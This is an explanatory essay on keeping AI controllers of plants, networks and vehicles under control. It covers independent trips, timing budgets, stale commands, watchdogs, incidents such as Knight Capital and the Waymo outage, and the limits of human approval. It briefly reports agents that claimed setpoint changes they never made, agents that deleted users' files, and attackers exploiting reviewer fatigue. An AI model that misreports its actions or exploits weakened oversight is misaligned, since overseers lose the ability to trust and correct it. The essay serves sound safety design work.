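Critics object that separate protection works only against hazards that someone foresaw and that an instrument can measure. A level trip can stop an overflow, but it can't detect that an AI has mixed two liquids that slowly form a toxic product, or is wearing out a pump by changing its speed every few minutes. Computer networks and financial markets may have no physical quantity like a level to measure.

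AI strengthens the objection because it can run a plant in ways the hazard analysis didn't cover. Suppose operators always kept the tank at least half full, so nobody installed a low-level trip. An AI that learned to save energy by keeping the tank nearly empty could draw air into the outlet pump and damage it, even if every existing trip worked. The unfamiliar valve movements that worried operators at Yokkaichi were a harmless example of AI running a plant in an unexpected way.

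The tradition's best reply is that engineers have to foresee the harm but not its cause. Nobody needed to know which programming error would affect the Therac-25 to see that it should not deliver a huge dose. Leveson and Turner note that the single-pulse shutdown protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, since it responds to the radiation itself. The tank's trip likewise protects against unforeseen AI mistakes, as long as they result in a high level in the tank.

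This reply does not help with the nearly empty tank, where the harm itself was unforeseen. Engineers in this tradition handle such cases through change management. Before the AI takes over, they either repeat the hazard analysis for every state it could reach or confine it to the range the old analysis covered. Google gave up some energy savings by accepting a narrow operating range for its cooling system. Confinement is more dependable, because a new analysis can have gaps of its own.

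Engineers can foresee some harms that they cannot measure quickly enough, such as contamination that only a laboratory can detect. A plant can hold each batch until the laboratory has tested it, which separates the protection from the AI by procedure instead of by wiring. If the plant can neither measure a harm in time nor contain it, this view implies that the AI should not control the valves that could cause it.

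## Is there time to check before acting?

A trip, an automatic check or an operator can prevent harm only by acting within the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industry association EEMUA, follows IEC 61508 in defining this as the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. If the AI requests a net inflow of 0.25 cubic metres a minute when the tank holds 7 cubic metres, the process safety time is 12 minutes. The alarm sounds with 8 minutes left, and the level reaches the trip point with 4 minutes left.

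Some engineers measure process safety time from the original failure, and others from the trip point. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) uses the trip point because nobody may know when the failure began. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) keeps both measures and calls the shorter one the available response time. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* describes work on another term, maximum equipment response time, because process safety time only partly helps in deciding how fast equipment must be. A supplier who promises that a trip will respond within the tank's process safety time could therefore mean within 12 minutes or within 4 minutes.

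The trip's sensor, logic and valve all have to finish within those 4 minutes. Dearden also subtracts any delay caused by the tolerance in the trip's setting. If the tank's trip might not act until the volume reaches 9.1 cubic metres, it loses 24 seconds. A common rule of thumb is that the trip should need less than half the available time. Dearden says this margin allows for valves that begin to stick and sensors that become fouled. A response that slows by 7 percent a year takes twice as long after ten years. The tank's ordinary inlet valve takes two minutes to close, which uses up that entire half, so the trip needs its own faster valve.

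People need longer, so suppose the plant allows operators 10 minutes from the alarm to shut the inlet. The tank has room for 2 more cubic metres when the alarm sounds, so the net inflow must stay at or below 0.2 cubic metres a minute. If operators are also meant to act before the trip does, they have only 1 cubic metre to work with, and the limit falls to 0.1. Limiting how fast the AI can change the level gives people more time for oversight without making them react faster. The tank also fills more slowly, since going from 7 to 8 cubic metres takes 5 minutes at 0.2 and 10 minutes at 0.1, instead of 4.

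The limit provides this time only if the rest of the plant works. If the outlet blocks while the net inflow is 0.2 cubic metres a minute, the whole inlet flow of 0.7 cubic metres a minute stays in the tank. Operators then have less than 3 minutes from the alarm instead of 10, and the trip has 86 seconds to act. EEMUA notes that a safety system should be fast enough "under worst case conditions", and for this tank a blocked outlet is much closer to the worst case than a bad request from the AI.

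### Adding up the delays

To find out whether a correction will arrive in time, engineers add up every delay between the fault and the correction's effect. Suppose the outlet blocks when the tank holds 7 cubic metres and the inlet flow is 0.7 cubic metres a minute. The level reaches the trip after 2 minutes 51 seconds, and without a trip the tank overflows after 4 minutes 17 seconds. The AI has to detect the problem and close the inlet, and a person has to approve the command. The delays might look like this:

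| Stage | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the level and sending the reading | 5 s | 20 s |
| Waiting for the AI's next cycle | 30 s | 60 s |
| AI inference (computing the command) | 3 s | 10 s |
| Automatic check | 1 s | 1 s |
| Human approval | 30 s | 5 min |
| Closing the inlet valve | 90 s | 2 min |
| Total | 2 min 39 s | 8 min 31 s |

The typical total is short enough to avoid even the trip. In the worst case, the valve would have closed more than 4 minutes after the tank overflowed. Without the approval step, the worst-case total is 3 minutes 31 seconds, which is short enough to prevent an overflow but not a trip.

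The process can also add delay. The tank adds almost none, because the level stops rising as soon as the inflow stops. The test chamber in Joo and Kim's experiment has a time constant of about 3 hours, so it would keep responding to a bad setpoint long after someone had corrected it.

Designers have to plan for the worst-case delay, because an average hides the rare long delays that a controller running all year will encounter. If an AI sends a command every five minutes and 1 percent are late, that is more than 1,000 late commands a year.

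*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers choosing AI models for robots, recommends setting the deadline from the controller's needs before measuring any model, so that engineers don't choose a deadline their favourite model happens to meet. They then measure the whole delay, from the newest camera frame to a plan the controller can use, and compare its 95th percentile with the deadline. This test is much stricter than using an average, but a model could pass it and still miss the deadline 1 time in 20. At one command every five minutes, that would be about 5,000 misses a year, so the controller still needs a safe way to handle late plans.

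*PhyAI* (2026), a paper on software for running robot models, points out that transport, queueing and controller overhead can make a control loop late even when the model finishes in time. Measuring the model's latency alone is therefore not enough.

### Acting on an old reading

If the AI proposes an optional change, such as starting to fill a tank whose level is steady, a person can take ten minutes to approve it without using any process safety time. Waiting is a problem when the level is already changing, because the reading behind the proposal becomes outdated.

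Suppose the tank is filling at 0.2 cubic metres a minute and the latest reading is two minutes old. The reading is 7.0 cubic metres, but the tank now holds 7.4. The safety filter limits the net inflow per minute to 0.1 times the space left below 9 cubic metres, so it permits 0.2 cubic metres a minute when the correct limit is 0.16. The filter's formula and arithmetic are both right, and the error comes from the old reading.

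A constant delay of two minutes would not by itself push this tank past 9 cubic metres, because the filter starts reducing the flow early. A filter with a factor of 0.5, however, would leave the AI's request for 0.25 unchanged until the reading reached 8.5, when the tank would already hold 9. Intervening early and gently therefore helps with late readings as well as slow valves.

It doesn't help if the reading stops updating. If the gauge's connection fails and the filter keeps using 7.0, it goes on permitting 0.2 indefinitely. The tank fills from 7.4 cubic metres to the trip level in 8 minutes and would overflow 5 minutes later.

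One solution is to timestamp every reading and assume the worst case since then. If the net inflow cannot have exceeded 0.25 cubic metres per minute, a tank that held 7.0 cubic metres two minutes ago holds at most 7.5 now. The filter would then permit a flow of 0.15, slightly less than the correct 0.16. As the reading ages, the permitted flow falls to zero. This works only if the net inflow stays below the assumed maximum, and a blocked outlet would push it far above 0.25.

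Old commands cause a similar problem. According to *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, if a robot keeps applying its last command while it waits for a new one, the error grows throughout the delay because nothing corrects it.

### Where AI is fast enough

The time available for a decision varies enormously between kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Approximate time scale |
|---|---|
| Relays that protect power lines | tens of milliseconds |
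| Robots handling objects | 33 milliseconds or less |
| Near-real-time control of radio networks | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Driving assistance | about 100 milliseconds |
| Changes to cloud services | seconds to minutes |
| Setpoints in process plants | minutes to hours |

The robot figure comes from *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) and applies to tasks that need 30 updates a second. The radio figure is from Belter and Głąbowski.

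Language models have become fast enough for some of these uses. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) ran three sizes of the Llama 3 model on a powerful workstation. The models had to warn a simulated driver or operate the brakes, using at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. Over 300 runs, the slowest answer was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. A car travelling at 18 metres a second, one of the speeds in the simulation, covers 11 metres in 613 milliseconds.

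Prahlad and colleagues then used these worst times as deadlines, and the models still missed them occasionally because other parts of the program competed for the computer, requests arrived every 100 milliseconds, and some driving situations took longer to process. A model can therefore take longer than its slowest test result. Gaining speed also reduced quality. The smallest model gave wrong instructions, and the simulated car failed to stop at a stop sign.

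Models reached over a network tend to be slower. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) measured 27 live calls to a language model that adjusted how roadside computers scheduled work for autonomous vehicles. The calls took 3.0 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 4.3 seconds. The paper concludes that the model must stay out of the path of individual tasks and adjust the scheduling rules on a slower timescale.

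*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for telecoms. It estimates that large models take 200 milliseconds to several seconds per query, and proposes that they plan over seconds or minutes while small, fast controllers act within milliseconds. It also says that nobody has published a formal analysis of whether radio networks remain stable with a language model in the control loop.

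On these figures, a language model could propose a setpoint every five minutes and leave most of that interval for checks, but it could not replace a protective relay. Process plants already divide the work this way between regulatory and supervisory control.

Checking in time is harder with robots, because the AI often chooses the movements itself. Many models work around the time limit by producing a sequence of actions, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next one. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SmolVLA, a small model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. With the settings its developers released, SmolVLA took 400 milliseconds on average to compute a sequence, and 612 at the 95th percentile. A robot making 20 moves a second finishes a 20-move sequence in one second,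 so the next sequence has to arrive within that time.

Huang and colleagues recorded the model's response times on a small computer meant for robots and compared them with the one-second deadline. The standard version met the deadline in all 395 requests. A compressed version missed it in all 423, because the computer had to expand the compressed numbers again before each calculation. Compressing a model to save memory can therefore make it slower. The comparison used recorded times, so it does not establish that a robot would have moved well.

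Longer sequences of moves give the model more time, but the robot acts on older images. In simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 76 percent of the time when it made 20 moves before looking again, and 56 percent when it made 50. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### How fast the check itself is

The check itself needs part of the available time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a Simplex design on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

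Engineers can calculate the recoverable region before the robot starts or while it runs. If they do it in advance, the monitor needs only a quick lookup during the run, but a single region has to be safe on every bend the robot might meet. That makes the region small, so the monitor interrupts the AI more often than necessary. A calculation during the run can use the actual bend and allow the AI more freedom, but it may not finish within the control period. In the version by Maderbacher and colleagues, the trusted controller is already in charge while the software attempts a new proof, so a slow proof reduces performance but not safety.

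Jäger and colleagues sorted bends into ranges by curvature and calculated a safe region for each range beforehand, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the trusted controller. As the robot drives, the software estimates the curvature ahead and permits only states that are safe for every range that might apply. This method allows a larger safe region than a single one covering all bends, and it needs little computing during driving. It works only for bends within the prepared ranges.

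Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long. Both fit easily within the robot's 50-millisecond control period. The average check used less than 0.1 percent of that period and the slowest used 8 percent, so allowing only the average time would have been too little. Jäger and colleagues say the gap needs a formal timing analysis, since 4.13 milliseconds is only the longest time they observed.

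The robot's own slow response mattered far more. In an idealised simulation, the monitor could keep the robot safe by predicting its position one control period ahead. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults on the real robot, a one-period prediction let it stray as far as 11 metres from the path. With a prediction of 10 periods, or half a second, the robot still left the permitted zone three times. At 15 periods it stayed within 0.7 metres of the path. The calculation was fast enough throughout, but predicting only one period ahead left the real wheels and motors too little time to respond.

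### Knight Capital, August 2012

Software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, sent faulty orders to the market faster than staff could work out what was wrong. The incident did not involve AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes it in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the stock exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

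In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any harm. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of them emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

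Once the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted completed trades. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

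Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building at the market opening, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. When trading was heavy, the tool fell behind and its reports became inaccurate. The account where the trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have acted within about a second.

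Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

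No one could have approved each order at this speed. Supervision afterwards also failed, since even a well-informed person who took one minute to react would have let through almost 90,000 trades. A simple automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been much more likely to work. The SEC gives this check as an example of a missing control.

### The DynamoDB outage, October 2025

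The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, also did not involve AI. It began with an automatic check that had gone out of date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the automation removed the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. An AWS program called the Planner produced plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently to apply the latest plan. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place.

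On the night of 19 October, one Enactor checked its plan and then was unusually slow to apply it, having to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them. When the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia, it relied on its outdated check and overwrote the new plan with its old one.

By then, the faster Enactor had started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this immediately removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

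The addresses vanished at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers had identified the cause by 12:38 am and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am. They took more than two and a half hours to undo damage that the automation had done immediately.

Other systems then had timing problems too. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its connection to each one, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue until the software could make no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually recovered by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines.

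Later that morning, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy, so the system removed working capacity. Engineers had to switch off part of the automation at 9:36 am to restore it. According to AWS, the disruption ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove after failed health checks. Like limiting the tank's inflow, this reduces the damage a mistaken action can do before someone can intervene.

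### Making a late command harmless

The simplest way to keep a delay from turning a good command into a harmful one is an expiry time. The AI attaches to each command the time of the reading it used, and the control layer rejects the command once that reading is more than, say, one minute old. The command can also specify how long its effect should last. To fill the tank for three minutes, the AI should send "0.25 for three minutes, then zero", so that losing the connection doesn't leave the inlet open. Expiry times need synchronized clocks, because if the control layer's clock ran two minutes slow, old commands would look fresh.

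Approvals should expire too. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, an AI controller issues a command to save energy by switching off a radio carrier, one of the frequency bands a mobile network transmits on. The command passes its check because traffic is low. Before it takes effect, another controller predicts a surge in traffic, so the approval no longer makes sense. A second check could reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

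This second check has to happen at the moment of action. An expiry time alone might not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because the slow Enactor could have passed that check too and then stalled again before writing. A safer design numbers the plans and has the system that stores them reject any plan older than the one it holds. That system compares and updates in a single step, so no delay can come between the two. For the tank, the flow controller would compare the command with the current level immediately before moving the valve.

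Checking again takes time, which is scarce in a loop that must finish within 10 milliseconds. Belter and Głąbowski recommend measuring checks that delay a command separately from those that can run alongside it. The tank's filter needs only a simple calculation, so it can run just before every command. A long simulation could run in parallel and withdraw the command if it found a problem, as long as the plant could still undo the command's effects by then.

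A watchdog timer deals with an AI that stops responding. The AI has to reset the timer regularly, and if it runs out, the fallback controller takes over. For the tank, a watchdog might wait two minutes before closing the inlet, which takes another two. At a net inflow of 0.2 cubic metres per minute, the tank gains up to 0.8 cubic metres in that time, so the engineer has to leave at least that much room below the trip.

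An ordinary watchdog timer detects only when a system stops sending signals, so it would not have helped at Knight, where the router never stopped sending orders. An AI that is stuck on an old reading could also keep resetting the timer. The control layer can prevent this by accepting a reset only if the AI has used a new reading and finished its calculation.

Engineers also have to decide in advance what equipment should do when an answer is late. *Beyond LLM Serving* describes robots that repeat old actions when the model is late, which makes their movements visibly jerky. In the scheduling system from *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, the computers keep the last settings or return to a default rule. Prahlad and colleagues' driving coach has a deadline handler, code that runs when the model is late and can brake hard or pull the car over.

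The right response depends on what happens while the equipment waits. A cooling system with a steady load can probably keep its last setpoint for a few minutes. A tank that is filling can't wait that long, so the control layer should stop the inflow at the deadline and discard the AI's answer if it arrives later. If an order router is sending unwanted trades, the control layer should disconnect it before the problem is diagnosed.

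## Can people supervise at the rate AI acts?

An operator may need only 30 seconds to approve a command for one tank, but control room operators supervise much more than one tank. Suppose an AI proposes a change every five minutes on each of 40 control loops. That makes 480 proposals an hour, or one every 7.5 seconds. At 30 seconds each, reviewing an hour's proposals would take four hours, so the plant would need four people who did nothing else.

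### How much one operator can follow

Process plants face a similar problem when alarms come faster than an operator can handle them, so they already limit the alarm rate. The two main references are EEMUA's Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems, and ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation standard. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes. Ten or more in ten minutes count as an alarm flood.

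| Demand on one operator | Approximate rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Acceptable average for alarms | 6 |
| Highest manageable average for alarms | 12 |
| Alarm flood | 60 or more |
| AI proposals on 40 loops | 480 |
| Alarms at Milford Haven in the last 11 minutes | 750 |

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later escaping hydrocarbons exploded. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid had built up in one part of the plant and overflowed into another. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The alarms were too numerous and too poorly ranked for the operators to pick out the ones that mattered.

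The alarm limits don't transfer exactly to AI proposals, because an alarm needs a response, whereas an operator can let most proposals lapse. But 480 proposals an hour is 40 times the highest manageable alarm rate, and operators must still handle the alarms too. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewing the AI's advice had two valves to set about every 15 minutes, or about 8 settings an hour. That helps explain why they could review the advice for one column for six months.

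Harmful proposals are also rare, which makes them harder to notice. If 1 proposal in 5,000 is dangerous, the operator sees about one in a 12-hour shift, among more than 5,700 others. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

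### How supervision weakens

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, or to stop looking when it raises no warning, even if other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had the same gauges and no aid.

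People reviewing the work of current AI agents make similar mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they left the fault in place in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

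Participants who caught a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones. Nobody in the study reviewed code written by a person, so it's unclear how much the AI's authorship mattered. The confidence ratings are still a warning for control rooms, because asking participants whether they were sure would have caught few of their mistakes.

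Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening in a system, what it implies and what is likely to come next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which participants made navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. The full-automation group had noticed the basic facts but understood them less well. Similarly, an operator approving inflow changes might know that the tank holds 8 cubic metres without realising that the AI has been compensating for an outlet that is slowly blocking.

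Lost skill makes supervision even harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not automate. Operators who only monitor get little practice, so their skills fade, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster and weighs more information than a person, the person cannot check those decisions in real time.

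Some recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could account for part of the drop.

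Some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots mostly still handled the aircraft well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If plant operators are similar, they will lose the ability to judge when a valve should be moved sooner than the ability to move it.

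### What people do with approval requests

Approval fatigue is best documented among people who use AI agents on their own computers, where one session can involve hundreds of actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted home directories, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

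Problems with the user's review were a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. Some reports involved both problems.

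Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, so poor review was the least common of the three causes. The reports include only cases that someone made public, so they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm or how often an attentive user prevented it.

In 2026 submissions to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview says that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users more reason to reduce it. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by deliberately tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Agent companies benefit commercially from fewer approval prompts, but their concern is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues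 found.

People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. Anthropic's data on its users show that experienced people let agents act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step, which works only if they can see the trouble in time to intervene.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available and the AI's recent record. One checked an AI's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Several knowingly checked less, while others realised they were doing so only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some kept approving steps and asking for fixes without considering what the AI was doing, so a log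 of approvals is weak evidence that anyone supervised the work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these effects reinforce one another and that using AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. The position paper draws on other people's experiments, and most of the evidence on long-term skill loss comes from older kinds of automation. Still, it identifies a problem with relying on approval as a permanent safeguard. A plant could test its operators in the first month, find that they review well, and have much weaker supervision two years later, even with the same staff and screen.

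### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

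In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) says that it detected some dark signals as early as noon but had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and after more than 96 percent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the backlog caused fewer than 1,593.

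*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides did not clear the backlog quickly.

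According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline too. Its representatives would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars, but Waymo (2026) had already reported that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars on 17 February, or one for every 43.

That ratio can be adequate on a normal day. If each car asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, a worker would be busy for about 21 minutes an hour. But this assumes that the cars need help at different times. A power cut affects hundreds at once, and the average rate is then a poor guide to how long a car will wait. Such a surge is the human equivalent of a common-cause failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the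 Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of agents can fail.

A process plant could have the same problem. Suppose the AI on 40 loops normally refers 6 proposals an hour to the operator, and then the steam supply fails and all 40 loops need a decision at once. At 30 seconds each, the operator takes 20 minutes to get through them all. Without a trip, the tank filling at 0.25 cubic metres a minute would have overflowed after 12 minutes.

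Waymo says it has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. The second change replaces many small decisions with one large one. The plant could likewise give its operator a single command that puts every loop that depends on steam into a safe state. Waymo has not published a test of how its changes would perform in another outage of this size.

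Outsiders cannot easily judge whether other companies have enough staff. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their workers intervene. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the outage highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators.

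### Asking people to decide less often

The most common response is to refer only consequential or uncertain actions to a person, as Microsoft recommended in the same US consultation. To cut 480 proposals an hour to 6, the AI could refer no more than 1 in 80, and fewer if the operator also has alarms to answer. But even if requests are rare on average, many can arrive at once, as in San Francisco. A plant therefore needs to test its staffing against the worst event it can foresee that would affect many loops together, and decide what each loop should do while it waits for an answer.

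A person can also approve a plan instead of each command. The AI might propose to bring the tank to 8 cubic metres by 10:15 and hold it there. If each of the 40 loops needed one new plan per eight-hour shift, the operator would review 5 an hour. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made, so a plant would need an automatic check that every command stays within the approved plan. Plan review clearly reduces the number of decisions, but it is much less certain that it helps people catch more harmful actions.

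Another remedy is to show people what an action does instead of the command that does it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer and lists the affected files, so that the user can keep or discard them at the end. It prompts the user beforehand only about sensitive, irreversible actions, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same rate as without the file system, and users had to respond less often. In 11 further tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the system held back the changes in the other 3 for the user to reject.

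This is the best measured way to reduce requests, but the measurements do not show that a tired user would reject those last three changes. It is also harder to apply to a plant, which cannot hold a valve movement in a temporary layer. The nearest equivalent is a forecast, such as "the tank will hold 8.25 cubic metres in five minutes" in place of "net inflow 0.25". An operator can judge the forecast more easily, but it would be wrong if the outlet were blocked.

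### Keeping people alert and in practice

A supervisor can check a random sample of actions after the AI has carried them out. Suppose an operator reviews 24 of the 480 changes each hour. If a fault makes 1 change in 20 harmful, each hour's sample has about a 71 percent chance of including at least one harmful change. If the operator recognises only 39 percent of harmful changes, the proportion that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught, the chance of discovering the fault in that hour falls to about 38 percent.

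Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find an AI that has started to go wrong repeatedly, but a poor way to stop a single dangerous command. It also finds harm only after it has happened. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered their files, 40 percent of the losses were permanent.

Seeding test cases means slipping bad proposals into the queue to see whether the operator rejects them. The control layer has to block these proposals even if the operator approves them. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. Seeding measures how well people are reviewing, which neither an approval log nor the reviewers' own confidence can do.

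It may also improve their reviewing. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, gave searchers short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. This kept them more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the proportion of hidden faults they caught rose from 28 to 51 percent. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

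Seeing the AI fail may make people more alert only briefly. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task the AI had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When the AI completed a task correctly in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group included only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If alertness fades this quickly, an operator who sees a proposal every 7.5 seconds would need an impractical number of seeded cases, and the plant would have to reduce the number of proposals first.

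Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Both measures are sensible and cheap, but they do not test either. Training alone may have limited effect, since some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already knew they were checking too little.

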